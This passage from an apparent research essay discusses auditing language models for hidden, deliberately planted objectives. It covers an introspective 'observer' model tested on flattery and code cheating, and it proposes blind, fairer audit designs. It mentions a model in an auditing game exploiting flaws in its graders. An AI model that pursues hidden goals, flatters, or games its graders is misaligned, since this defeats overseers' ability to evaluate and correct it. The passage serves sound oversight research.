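An empiricist can add that experimenters themselves discovered the weaknesses of planted tests, and that better tests are already leading to better tools. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model with an added "observer" role, which shares the model's weights and answers questions about its behaviour. The observer's training included predicting the effects of prompt edits, using data made by Karvonen and colleagues' method. On five new tests, including ones for flattery and cheating on code, the observer averaged 0.907 on the same kind of score as in the table above. An outside model that read the transcripts scored 0.828, and activation oracles scored 0.796.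 Two larger models trained on the same data did much worse than the observer, which suggests that sharing the model's weights helped. Karvonen and colleagues had looked for a similar advantage in two smaller models and found none.

The observer still answers questions that somebody has thought to ask. If nobody suspects a goal, nobody will ask about it.

### A fairer test

In a fairer test, researchers would plant each objective in several ways, including during ordinary training and through another model's answers, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend. They would match the resulting models on how strongly they showed the objective and check that the planting hadn't damaged them. They would also include models with no planted objective, keep the kinds of objective secret, and penalise false alarms.

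Researchers could go further by not choosing the objective at all. In the mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, developers create the conditions for a goal but don't decide which one the mouse will learn. Researchers could train many networks on similarly ambiguous tasks and record what each does in a set of new situations. Investigators who hadn't seen the results would then examine the networks and predict what each one did. Their predictions would be checked against the recorded behaviour, so nobody would need to describe the correct goal in words.

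Some of the new situations should separate goals from habits by blocking the usual route to an outcome or offering a better one. The model in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game passed a test like this when it exploited flaws in its graders that it had never exploited in training.

Theory-first researchers could enter by stating in advance what structure they expect a goal to have and what each network will do if they find that structure in it. They would compete against investigators using existing tools and people who had only watched the networks during training.
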